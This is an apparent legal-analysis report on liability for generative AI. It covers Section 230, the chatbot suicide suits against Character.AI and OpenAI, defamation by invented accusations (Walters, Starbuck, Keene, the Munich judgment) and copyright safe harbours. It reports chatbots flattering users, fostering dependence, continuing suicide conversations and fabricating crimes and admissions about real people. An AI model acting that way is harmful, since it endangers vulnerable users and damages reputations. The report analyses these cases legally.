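Volokh and Cox oppose immunity for generative AI. Cox co-wrote the statute, and Reason quotes his view that a company qualifies for immunity only if it did not contribute to creating the content. His opinion does not bind courts, but it fits the statute's words "in part". During a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Gorsuch also suggested that AI that writes poems or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content. Reason considers whether the chatbot itself could count as the separate content provider. That would leave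 the victim with nobody to sue, since a chatbot has no money and no legal personality. Volokh objects that immunity would cut off "any recourse". The case for immunity seems weakest for invented facts about third parties.

Few courts have ruled on the question. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts two lines of cases from the federal court in northern California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a website that used generative AI to moderate posts kept its immunity. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck*, the court denied immunity, at an early stage, to a platform whose tools had altered or produced advertisements.

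The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost money on a Chinese penny stock that scammers promoted, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, call the decision unprecedented. The judge accepted that text or images chosen by Meta's algorithm, with only "inspiration" from the scammers, could be Meta's own creation. But a company without immunity can still win, and the plaintiffs in *Bouck* and a related suit lost, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March 2026 over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and their suit could test the limits further, according to Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026).

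Congress has considered settling the matter by statute. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill whose main effect would be to remove section 230 as a defence to claims about generative AI, but another senator blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote. In 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would direct attention to how companies build AI systems by treating the systems as products and letting people sue over defective designs.

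Many plaintiffs have tried to make the question of immunity irrelevant. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, claimants are shifting to framings that do not depend on treating the company as a publisher. The suits over chatbots and suicide follow this approach.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports her allegation that a chatbot asked him about suicidal thoughts and then gave a response that appeared to normalise them.

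In addition to that reply, Garcia based her case on allegations that the company had designed its characters to seem human and create dependence, let them have sexual conversations with minors, and failed to check ages properly. As evidence of what the company knew, her complaint cited the founders' earlier work at Google, which had declined to release a similar chatbot because of safety concerns. She has said that she did not know what her son was talking to, so nobody in the family could have notified the company. Under a rule that required notice, the company would have had no duty before he died.

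In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists negligence and wrongful death among the other claims. In the European Union, a revised product liability directive expressly covers software.

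In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle the case, along with similar ones from Texas, Colorado and New York, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. According to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*, Character.AI and Google committed to new safety features for users under 18 but did not disclose any payment.

Character.AI's changes became broader over time. In October 2024 it announced a message that directs users to a crisis line when they mention self-harm, and changes to reduce sensitive content for minors. In December it introduced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November and introduce new age checks. The crisis message works like a class filter. The ban withdraws open-ended chat from minors, which is a systemic fix for those the age checks identify, but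 it does not make the characters safer for vulnerable adults.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They alleged that GPT-4o, the model he used, made him dependent on it through its memory of earlier conversations, its flattery and its displays of empathy. They also alleged that OpenAI had shortened safety testing to release the model before a competitor's, and that the product continued conversations about suicide when it should have ended them.

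OpenAI had more information about Raine than Character Technologies apparently had about Setzer. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content. Even if no employee read them, and OpenAI therefore had no actual knowledge in the ordinary sense, the flags make it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. They also suggest that OpenAI could have detected the problem without anyone reporting it.

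OpenAI denies responsibility. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes the company's answer that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer questions about self-harm and directed Raine more than 100 times to crisis lines or people he trusted. If so, the narrow safeguard worked many times but did not prevent the death. The dispute is then about how the product behaved over months, which cannot be measured by checking a single output.

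On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025). The company acknowledged in the post that its safety training could become less reliable in long conversations, an underlying cause that some of the later changes addressed.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, which let parents link accounts, set quiet hours and receive some alerts. In October it reported that it had retrained its default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. The new version behaved as intended in 91 per cent of OpenAI's difficult test conversations about self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous one. In January 2026 the company began using software to estimate users' ages and apply stricter settings to those who were probably minors. The next month it removed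 GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The retraining was a systemic fix that also protected adults, whereas parental controls leave the model unchanged and depend on parents to use them.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. Very few of them would report an answer to the company, so r in the cost model would be close to zero.

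### The suits that followed

In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine* (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

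Some of the newer complaints concern harms that would be hard to describe in a notice. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, says ChatGPT drew Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, into months of philosophical conversation that convinced him life was suffering. If so, the harm built up over those months, and removing any one answer would have changed little.

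In other cases OpenAI did have notice of a particular user, and it responded with a narrow fix. A woman who feared violence from her former boyfriend sued OpenAI in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI suspended his account on 8 April, when it says it first learned of the situation, and that a judge ordered it to keep the account blocked. Her lawyer says OpenAI had refused to act for months.

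The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 allege that such a block failed. Edelson, the law firm that represents the families, says on its page *Artificial Intelligence* that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account months earlier and that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk. It says the company banned the account without telling the police, and the attacker opened a second one. If these untested allegations from one side are true, the ban resembles deleting a file that the same user can upload again.

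In a Florida case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Knowledge still matters in design suits because negligence usually covers only foreseeable harm. But plaintiffs can try to prove foreseeability through internal tests, earlier incidents and staff warnings, without showing that anyone reported the particular conversation.

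State governments have opened another route. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts, following a similar suit by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively called its products safe when they were harmful. The states also object that the products use flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. A company could answer a deception claim by changing its advertising but not its model, so these suits will create pressure for a systemic fix only if the remedies extend to the product.

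### What prompted the changes

The suits, press coverage and political pressure arrived almost together.

| Date | Change | What happened shortly before or at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a crisis message and stricter content rules for minors | Garcia sues; national newspapers cover her son's death |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a model for teenagers | Two Texas families sue; the Texas attorney general opens an investigation |
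| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines sue; attorneys general send warnings; the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, demands information; the Senate holds a hearing |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces its ban on open-ended chat for minors | More families sue; California regulates companion chatbots; senators propose a national ban for minors |
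| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating ages | California's law takes effect |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The judge coordinates 13 suits; OpenAI says few people still choose the model |

The October 2024 changes are the best evidence that litigation had an effect, because no regulator had yet acted against Character.AI. But the effect of the suit is hard to separate from that of the publicity, since the suit prompted much of the coverage. The company had also made some improvements before Garcia filed.

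Regulators' influence is clearer in the ban on open-ended chat. Character.AI announced the ban one day after senators introduced their bill, and cited recent news reports and questions from regulators. This explanation is not conclusive, because a company being sued has little reason to credit the plaintiffs. California's new law required safeguards such as a protocol for suicidal users and reminders to minors that they were talking to a machine. It did not require a ban, so legal compliance alone cannot explain the decision.

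In August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them. Reuters had published the company's permissive internal guidelines about two weeks earlier, and Hawley had opened an inquiry. Neither Garcia nor the Raines had sued Meta. Publicity and political pressure can therefore lead a company to make this kind of change without a suit by an injured user, though Meta could see what such suits might cost.

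OpenAI had also made improvements before *Raine*. It said that GPT-5, released almost three weeks before the suit, gave at least 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The suit may have sped up this work and made it more visible, but did not start it. The commitments in the *Garcia* settlement are easier to attribute to litigation, but Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors before the settlement.

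### Using a later repair as evidence

A company that repairs a product after an injury might worry that a jury will treat the repair as an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff may not use it to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The plaintiff may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

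The rule has two justifications. A repair is weak evidence of earlier fault, because a careful company also learns from accidents. More importantly, lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. Suppose a provider faces 25 suits worth $4 million each, and a repair would raise the plaintiffs' chance of winning each one by ten percentage points. Without the rule, the repair would add $10 million to the provider's expected liability, on top of the engineering cost, so the provider might find a narrow fix that nobody noticed more attractive.

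The California Supreme Court doubted this reasoning for mass-produced goods in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), because a manufacturer would be unlikely to leave a defect unfixed and risk many more lawsuits just to keep one plaintiff from mentioning the repair. California therefore does not apply its version of the rule to strict liability claims. The coordinated ChatGPT cases include such claims and are in a California state court, so the families may be able to show a jury OpenAI's later safeguards. Rule 407 is a greater obstacle in a separate federal suit brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that this suit may proceed alongside a related state case.

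Even in federal court, Rule 407 excludes only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. In late April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. This was after Raine's death but more than three months before Soelberg's, so the rule would not prevent Soelberg's estate from using the rollback to argue that OpenAI already knew flattery could be dangerous.

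## False statements about people and businesses: notice as proof of fault, and direct liability

Section 230 probably does not shield a provider when its chatbot invents an accusation, so the victim can sue the provider for defamation. American defamation law has no takedown procedure and sets no deadline for removing a false statement, but a complaint can help the victim prove fault later. German courts, by contrast, have mostly treated the false answer as the provider's own statement and ordered the provider not to repeat it.

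### What a complaint proves in American law

Under American defamation law, a claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about them to someone else, and that the defendant was at fault. The required degree of fault depends on who the claimant is and what the statement concerns.

| Claimant | Fault the claimant must prove | What an earlier complaint adds |
|---|---|---|
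| Public figure | Actual malice (a knowing or reckless falsehood) | Often the main evidence |
| Private person, on a matter of public concern | Negligence, for harm the claimant can prove; actual malice, for presumed or punitive damages | Evidence of carelessness, and a route to larger damages |
| Private person, on a private matter | Negligence, in almost every state | Useful evidence, but not essential |

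A complaint does not show what the provider knew before receiving it. Suppose an employer reads in an AI-generated answer in February that the schoolteacher is an embezzler and rejects her application, and she complains to the provider in March. Her complaint does not show that the provider knew in February that the answer was false. To recover for the lost job, she would have to show that the provider was careless before anyone told it about her.

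### Volokh's duty to block

Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* describes two routes to liability, one of which is based on notice. When a company designs a chatbot, it is very unlikely to know which people the chatbot will defame, but it finds out when someone complains. In the draft that The Volokh Conspiracy serialised, Volokh compares the company to a newspaper reporter who calls the subject of a story, who says he never pleaded guilty to anything. A reporter who then publishes the story without checking shows reckless disregard for the truth, and Volokh thinks the same is true of an AI company that ignores a similar warning.

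The company must then take reasonable steps to block the accusation, and the filter described earlier would be enough. Volokh would require the company to prove that such a filter is unworkable. He doubts that a company whose model scores almost as well as the top tenth of bar exam candidates could show that it cannot check whether an answer links a particular name to an embezzlement conviction.

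He is inclined to think, however, that the company should not have to investigate when the chatbot accurately reports an allegation from a credible source and the subject denies it. The duty is therefore strongest for fabrications, such as a quotation that appears in no publication, because staff can check those with a quick search.

Some complaints are harder to classify. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* describes suits against Google and xAI by a man named Grybniak, who says their tools misdescribed a securities case against him and kept doing so after he reported the errors. An employee who searched his name to check the complaint would find a real case, and would have to understand that the provisions in it did not require fraudulent intent.

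### Volokh's theory of negligent design

Volokh's other theory, negligent design, does not depend on a complaint. One safer design he suggests is a program that checks whether a quotation exists in its training data before displaying it.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* proposes two more precautions. If checking quotations proves infeasible, the program could stop using quotation marks except in fiction and hypothetical examples. This would make a false accusation look less like a verified fact, though it would not remove it. The program could also recheck any answer that appears to accuse someone of misconduct. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for ten law professors with criminal convictions, it replied that one professor had faced allegations of plagiarism, but it withdrew the claim when he asked for more detail. He argues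 that if the program can find such an error on a second attempt, the company could have it recheck the answer before the user sees it.

The main practical difference between an automatic recheck and notice-and-blocking is that the recheck filters a whole class of outputs, so it also protects people who have never complained. Volokh also points out that a 100-page OpenAI document on the risks of GPT-4 never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. In product liability, a manufacturer's failure to consider a risk can be evidence of a defect.

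The law professor Nina Brown has developed a similar approach. In a Jotwell review of Brown's article, Margot Kaminski lists the possible defects it identifies, including using training data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accuracy, and failing to test the system or reduce hallucinations. Kaminski is unsure that the approach would survive recent Supreme Court decisions. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the court required proof of the speaker's state of mind to avoid deterring lawful speech. Kaminski sees room to distinguish AI defamation, but thinks Brown should have addressed the problem. Until a court accepts that distinction, a public figure will probably still need evidence of what people at the company knew, and the easiest way to create that evidence is to complain to the company.

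### Two replies to Volokh

The law professor John Goldberg, who reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell, finds most of it persuasive but expects fewer successful suits than Volokh does. He agrees that someone who lost a job because an employer read a false answer would have a strong claim. More often, the victim will hear about the accusation from a friend and will not know whether anyone else has seen it. Causation and damages are then hard to prove, especially because modern courts tend to limit juries' discretion over both. A prominent disclaimer does not defeat the claim, but it may make a judge more sceptical. Goldberg also thinks Congress might protect the industry after a few costly judgments, and he concludes that it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much.

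Under his argument, a provider has less incentive to make even a narrow fix, because a recurrence will cost it little if victims usually cannot show that anyone read the repeated accusation.

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) are more concerned about what liability would encourage companies to do. They expect courts to require specific knowledge, as in copyright. A company may be liable if it knows its software regularly produces a particular false statement and does nothing, but knowing only that the software sometimes produces falsehoods may not be enough.

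They warn that this could discourage repairs. A company that retrains its model on corrected answers creates evidence that it knew the model could make such errors, while a company that never checks for errors creates less evidence against itself. Other companies might add more warnings, or design models that say only pleasant things about people or nothing, which could hide true information about a sexual predator. Blocking individual sentences would also leave misleading associations in the model. One version of ChatGPT falsely stated that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets, possibly because he has written articles about trade secrets.

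Henderson and colleagues would remove state of mind from the test for liability when AI produces the defamatory statement. Liability would depend instead on whether the provider had followed standard practices for reducing false statements, which would give it a safe harbour. Those practices could include removing persistent errors after notice, with safeguards against people who report true statements as false. Cases would then focus on the model's design, as they do under Volokh's negligence theory. The proposal's effect would depend on who defines the standard. If the standard reflects common industry practice, it would protect a provider whose chatbot invents convictions as often as its competitors' chatbots do. The proposal also faces a constitutional difficulty, because the actual malice rule comes from the First Amendment and a legislature cannot repeal it. Henderson and colleagues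 reply that the reasons for the rule seem weaker when the speaker is a machine.

### *Walters*: a suit without an earlier complaint

American courts have had few chances to choose between these views. According to Bloomberg Government, most AI defamation suits have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often before a court ruled on the substance.

*Walters v. OpenAI* went further than most such cases. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued without first asking OpenAI for a correction. He relied in part on the company's marketing of ChatGPT as a research tool. In May 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence, a Georgia court ruled against him, partly because he had only general evidence of what OpenAI knew.

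The case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a provider that had ignored a complaint, and it was unusual in other ways. According to a later ruling in Keene's case, the journalist had received fictional answers from ChatGPT before, had seen several warnings, and was using a version that told him it could not do what he asked. The Georgia court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact.

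### *Starbuck*: letters of unknown content

Starbuck complained several times, although he has not yet proved any of his allegations. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. That month, Google merged Bard with its newer chatbot, Gemini. Starbuck sent the company two letters, in July and August 2025.

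Nine of the 22 outputs that came after the letters accuse him of sexual assault or abuse, or report such accusations. Others accuse him of stalking, lying about military service and shooting a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of these statements is true.

Google argued that the claim should fail because the complaint did not reveal what the letters said. Adams rejected this because, at that stage of a case, Delaware courts ask only whether it is reasonably conceivable that the claimant will succeed, a lower standard than in federal court, and they let claimants allege malice in general terms. Neither side had produced the letters, and Google was in effect asking Adams to assume that they were as unhelpful to Starbuck as possible. Adams instead considered it possible that they had identified the same 22 accusations. At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of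 actual malice.

The letters could have identified all 22 accusations only if Google's tools had made them by mid-August. If the story about the shooting first appeared in October, the letters could not have mentioned it, and Starbuck would have to argue that warning Google about some false accusations was enough to make it responsible for others.

Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required Starbuck to explain this at this stage, so he did not discuss which repairs were feasible.

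The judge also gave some weight to a supposed admission by Google's AI that the company had deliberately engineered it to damage Starbuck. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because a chatbot that invents crimes may also invent facts about its own design. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) calls such admissions "red herrings". Volokh thinks Starbuck's better argument is the allegation that Google kept publishing false statements after its executives and lawyers knew about them.

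### *Keene*: apologies and repetition

Keene alleges that he complained about four AI Overviews that appeared between 24 May and 27 June 2025, according to extracts from a September 2026 ruling published in Reason. Three of them falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence, and one of those added that he had murdered three women. They answered ordinary searches about his net worth and whether he was still alive, so it is hard for Google to argue, as it does against Starbuck, that the user provoked the errors.

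Keene says he complained on 27 May, on 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised each time. If so, someone at the company knew of the falsehoods. According to Bot Mutiny, his amended complaint alleges that on 15 June 2026 an AI Overview repeated a claim from one of the 2025 summaries, that he was serving a life sentence in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. If Keene proves this, Google either made no narrow fix for that claim or made one that did not last a year.

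The likely cause would have been fairly easy to find. Keene became known for helping the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer who is serving a life sentence in Butner. The summaries probably attributed Hall's sentence to Keene. Each cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement, so correcting the source would not have helped. A system that kept track of which person each fact in a source describes could have prevented all three errors, and similar ones about other people.

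Keene's newer complaints are less clear-cut. Besides the "kingpin" summary, he objects to one that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer". He pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, though the conviction was later expunged, and he denies selling guns. A filter would have to remove the exaggeration and keep the true part. The judge did not let him proceed over the fourth summary from 2025, which stated that he had a drug trafficking conviction.

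Judge Thomas Durkin let the claim proceed on the three summaries about a life sentence. He thought that someone who looks up a person on Google expects facts, unlike the journalist in *Walters*, who had deliberately asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work. Bot Mutiny reports that Keene is a limited public figure, meaning a public figure only for certain subjects, and must prove actual malice. Keene now argues that Google's failure to take reasonable steps over seventeen months proves it. The judge's September ruling did not find that Google had acted with malice.

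### Wolf River and the withdrawal of Gemma

A claimant who is not a public figure depends less on notice. PPC Land reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 after Google's AI summaries included a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the false claim. If the court treats Wolf River as a private business, the company can win by proving negligence and actual harm. It could then recover for sales it lost before Google learned of the problem, and could challenge the design of the summaries directly.

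Google's broadest known response to a false accusation followed a senator's letter, not a lawsuit over that accusation. In late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to the company's chief executive that Gemma, a Google model for software developers, had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it. The company said Gemma was not meant for factual questions from consumers. Developers could still download the model or use it through Google's programming interface.

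The withdrawal protected everyone Gemma might have defamed on that website, including people who had never complained. But it left the model unchanged, and other products built on Gemma could still produce the same accusation. Blackburn's letter, like Keene's complaints, gave notice of a specific falsehood, but she had published the letter and sat on the Senate committee that oversees much of technology policy. The response probably had more to do with her position than with defamation law.

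### The Munich judgment

The Munich case about Google's summaries has the clearest record of what happened after a complaint. The regional court decided the case on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026, 26 O 869/26). The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary. On 20 and 26 January, searches for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam" had produced AI Overviews containing allegations that it engaged in dubious business practices.

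The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February, by post and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process the complaint at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a new search produced a summary that, according to the publishers, was similar in its main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

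Later summaries warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that sources mentioned in a similar context. Google told the court that a revision through machine learning had removed the original text. The warning is unusually specific evidence of a repair because it corrected the confusion that had caused the false accusation. But Google could have achieved the same result with an instruction about this one publisher. Only tests on other easily confused companies would show whether the fix was systemic.

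Google mainly argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it could be liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. It said the complaints had not done this, because they did not explain why most of the statements were false and the summary did not mention the publishing house by its company name. It also said it could not know whether the publishers had links to the companies in the summary. A rule that depends on notice encourages defendants to argue about whether the victim complained well enough.

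The court avoided most of that argument by treating the summaries, which had their own wording and structure, as Google's own content. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court also reasoned that if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, a victim might have no remedy, because no other website had made the false statement. The court added that Google could have checked the summary against its sources without contacting anyone. It left open whether a duty to check arises only after notice, since the publishers had clearly given notice.

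The court granted an injunction against Google despite the repair. Under German law, a court presumes that someone who has made an unlawful statement may repeat it, and the usual way to rebut this is to sign a promise to pay a penalty for any repetition. Google had not signed one, and the court found that its algorithms could not reliably rule out a recurrence. Under the Munich rule, a provider does not get the benefit that a safe harbour would offer for prompt removal unless it also accepts the risk of paying for a later failure.

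Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The decision is preliminary. Xpert.Digital quotes a statement, apparently from Google: "We disagree with the ruling and plan to appeal." No ruling by a higher court had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

### Whether the order covers a reworded accusation

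The Munich order lists eight claims that Google must not make about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. They include allegations of involvement in scams, luring customers into subscription traps and frequently changing names to avoid identification. The order bans these claims as they appeared in the summaries, but the court declined to limit it to particular search terms, so Google could breach it in response to a completely different question.

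Under the core theory, German courts generally interpret such an order to cover other statements with the same essential content. A new summary that accused the publisher of tricking people into paid subscriptions would probably breach the order even if it shared no sentence with the old one. If the summary instead invented a criminal conviction for the managing director, the publisher would probably need a new order. The scope of the order is close to that of Facebook's duty in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*.

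A court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach, but only if Google was at fault. Google could defend itself by showing that it had taken all reasonable precautions against repetition. The order therefore gives Google a strong reason to build a good filter for the two companies it covers. It does not require Google to do anything for other companies that the system might confuse with fraudsters, although Google now knows that a German court may treat those errors as Google's own statements too.

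### Kiel, Hamburg, Frankfurt and Berlin

A court in Kiel had applied similar reasoning in February 2024, before any German ruling on AI Overviews. A business information service used software to process official company notices automatically. The software matched a notice to the wrong company, and the service reported that this company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The service removed the statement after a complaint but did not sign a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat it. The court held the service directly responsible because it had chosen to publish the software's results without human checks. As in Munich, prompt removal did not end the claim. The software was not a generative model, so its error was easier to trace and correct.

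In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok told a user on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it through Grok's account. That reasoning fits a public post better than a private chat. The Munich court relied instead on how Google's system had composed the answer. SKW Schwarz, a law firm, concludes more generally from recent German decisions that a provider largely loses the protection given to neutral intermediaries once people understand the output as the provider's own statement.

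Direct liability still requires a false statement. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* recounts a Frankfurt case in which plastic surgeons challenged an AI Overview under competition law. In September 2025 the court accepted that an incorrect summary could unlawfully harm a business, but it dismissed the case because this summary, read as a whole, was not false.

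The legal basis of the claim also matters. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) refused a perfume company an injunction over AI-generated content about imitation scents. The company relied on trademark and competition law, so the decision does not contradict the Munich court's view of false accusations. But it suggests that German courts will not hold providers responsible for every kind of commercial harm from AI output.

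### Data protection complaints about accuracy

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers individuals another route, which the Munich publishers could not use because they are companies. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand the correction or deletion of false data about themselves. They do not have to prove that anyone at the organisation knew about the error or acted with malice.

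In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The only available fix was therefore a narrow one that also removed true information. The group asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI ensured accuracy, order it to comply with the law, and impose a fine. The Austrian authority passed the case to its Irish counterpart, which was still handling it in March 2025.

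That month, noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false but correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop producing inaccurate results about him. Unlike the plaintiffs in the American suits, noyb directly demanded a change to the model.

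By then, ChatGPT could search the web, and it no longer repeated the story when asked who Holmen was. OpenAI pointed out that the complaint concerned an earlier version. But the company had introduced web search for all users, for commercial reasons, months before noyb complained, so the improvement is not evidence that notice works. It may also be incomplete, because the model could still contain the false association and produce it when it answers without searching. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision, so it is unclear whether a European authority would order a company to retrain a model because of a false statement about one person.

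### What a notice has to identify

No court has settled how precisely a victim must describe the problem, and the answer makes a large difference in Starbuck's case. Suppose his August letter had reported only the claim that several women had accused him of sexual assault. The table shows how many of the 22 later outputs that letter would cover under different rules.

| What Google would have to know about | Later outputs covered |
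|---|---|
| The exact sentence | None, unless the wording recurred |
| The same claim in any wording | 3 |
| Any invented sexual misconduct by Starbuck | 9 |
| Any invented misconduct by Starbuck | 22 |

The second row is closest to existing authority. It matches Volokh's filter, the specific knowledge that Henderson and colleagues expect American courts to require, and the Munich order once the core theory is applied. It also gives staff a definite claim to check. But it requires the victim to discover and report each new false statement, and a provider can meet its duty every time without investigating why the model keeps producing false statements about that person.

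A reasonable argument supports the last row. Reckless disregard includes publishing something despite serious doubts about its truth. A provider that has confirmed five invented crimes about one man has good reason to doubt the sixth, even if nobody has reported it. Keene's case fits this argument particularly well, because he says Google acknowledged the errors three times and because most of them probably had the same cause.

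The objection is that liability could also suppress true accusations. If three valid complaints made every later accusation against Keene risky, Google might stop mentioning his real guilty plea or block his name, as OpenAI did with several people who had complained about ChatGPT. Politicians would have an obvious reason to collect such complaints. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank in Florida, accepts that defamation law applies to AI but warns against liability rules that in effect censor speech in advance.

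A court could reduce that danger by not requiring a provider to block everything its model says about a person. Once a provider knows that its model tends to invent misconduct by that person, reasonable care might mean showing a new accusation only if the system has found a source that supports it. That test would allow a statement about Keene's guilty plea but not one about his life sentence. A provider that had built this check for people who complain could apply it to everyone else for little more than the cost of extra computing. Notice of a tendency is therefore more likely than notice of a single false statement to lead to a class filter or a systemic fix.

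Starbuck's case may be the first to require a court to decide whether a warning about some false accusations counts as notice of the rest. Once the letters are in evidence, the court can compare them with the 22 outputs, and it will have to decide this question if the letters do not cover them all.

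## Copyright complaints against AI generators

A copyright owner does not have to prove fault. A company that copies a protected work without permission is a direct infringer even if it did not know the work was protected, unless it has a defence such as fair use, which excuses some unlicensed copying. When a chatbot reproduces a song's lyrics, the owner can therefore sue the company without complaining first, provided the court finds that the company, rather than the user, made the copy.

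### Why the hosts' safe harbour probably does not apply

Section 512(c), the US takedown rule for hosts, covers material that a service stores "at the direction of a user". Someone who asks an image generator for a cartoon character supplies only a sentence, and the provider's model produces the picture. In *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, Lin and Guan (2025) give three reasons why the statute fits such services poorly: the provider helps make the output, several companies share responsibility for it, and there is no stable file to take down.

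A provider could still try to claim the safe harbour. Anderson, writing in New York University's *Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law* in autumn 2025, notes that courts have interpreted the statute's categories broadly and might treat an output saved in a user's chat history as hosted material. But a service that people can use without an account cannot identify repeat infringers, whom it must exclude to qualify. The copyright owner would also struggle to give the location of a copy that only the user can see. Anderson concludes that takedown would do almost nothing for owners and would give any provider that qualified undeserved protection.

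Some generators also publish users' creations in a public feed. Deleting a reported video might preserve the safe harbour for displaying it, but the provider could still be liable for generating it.

### What notice still does

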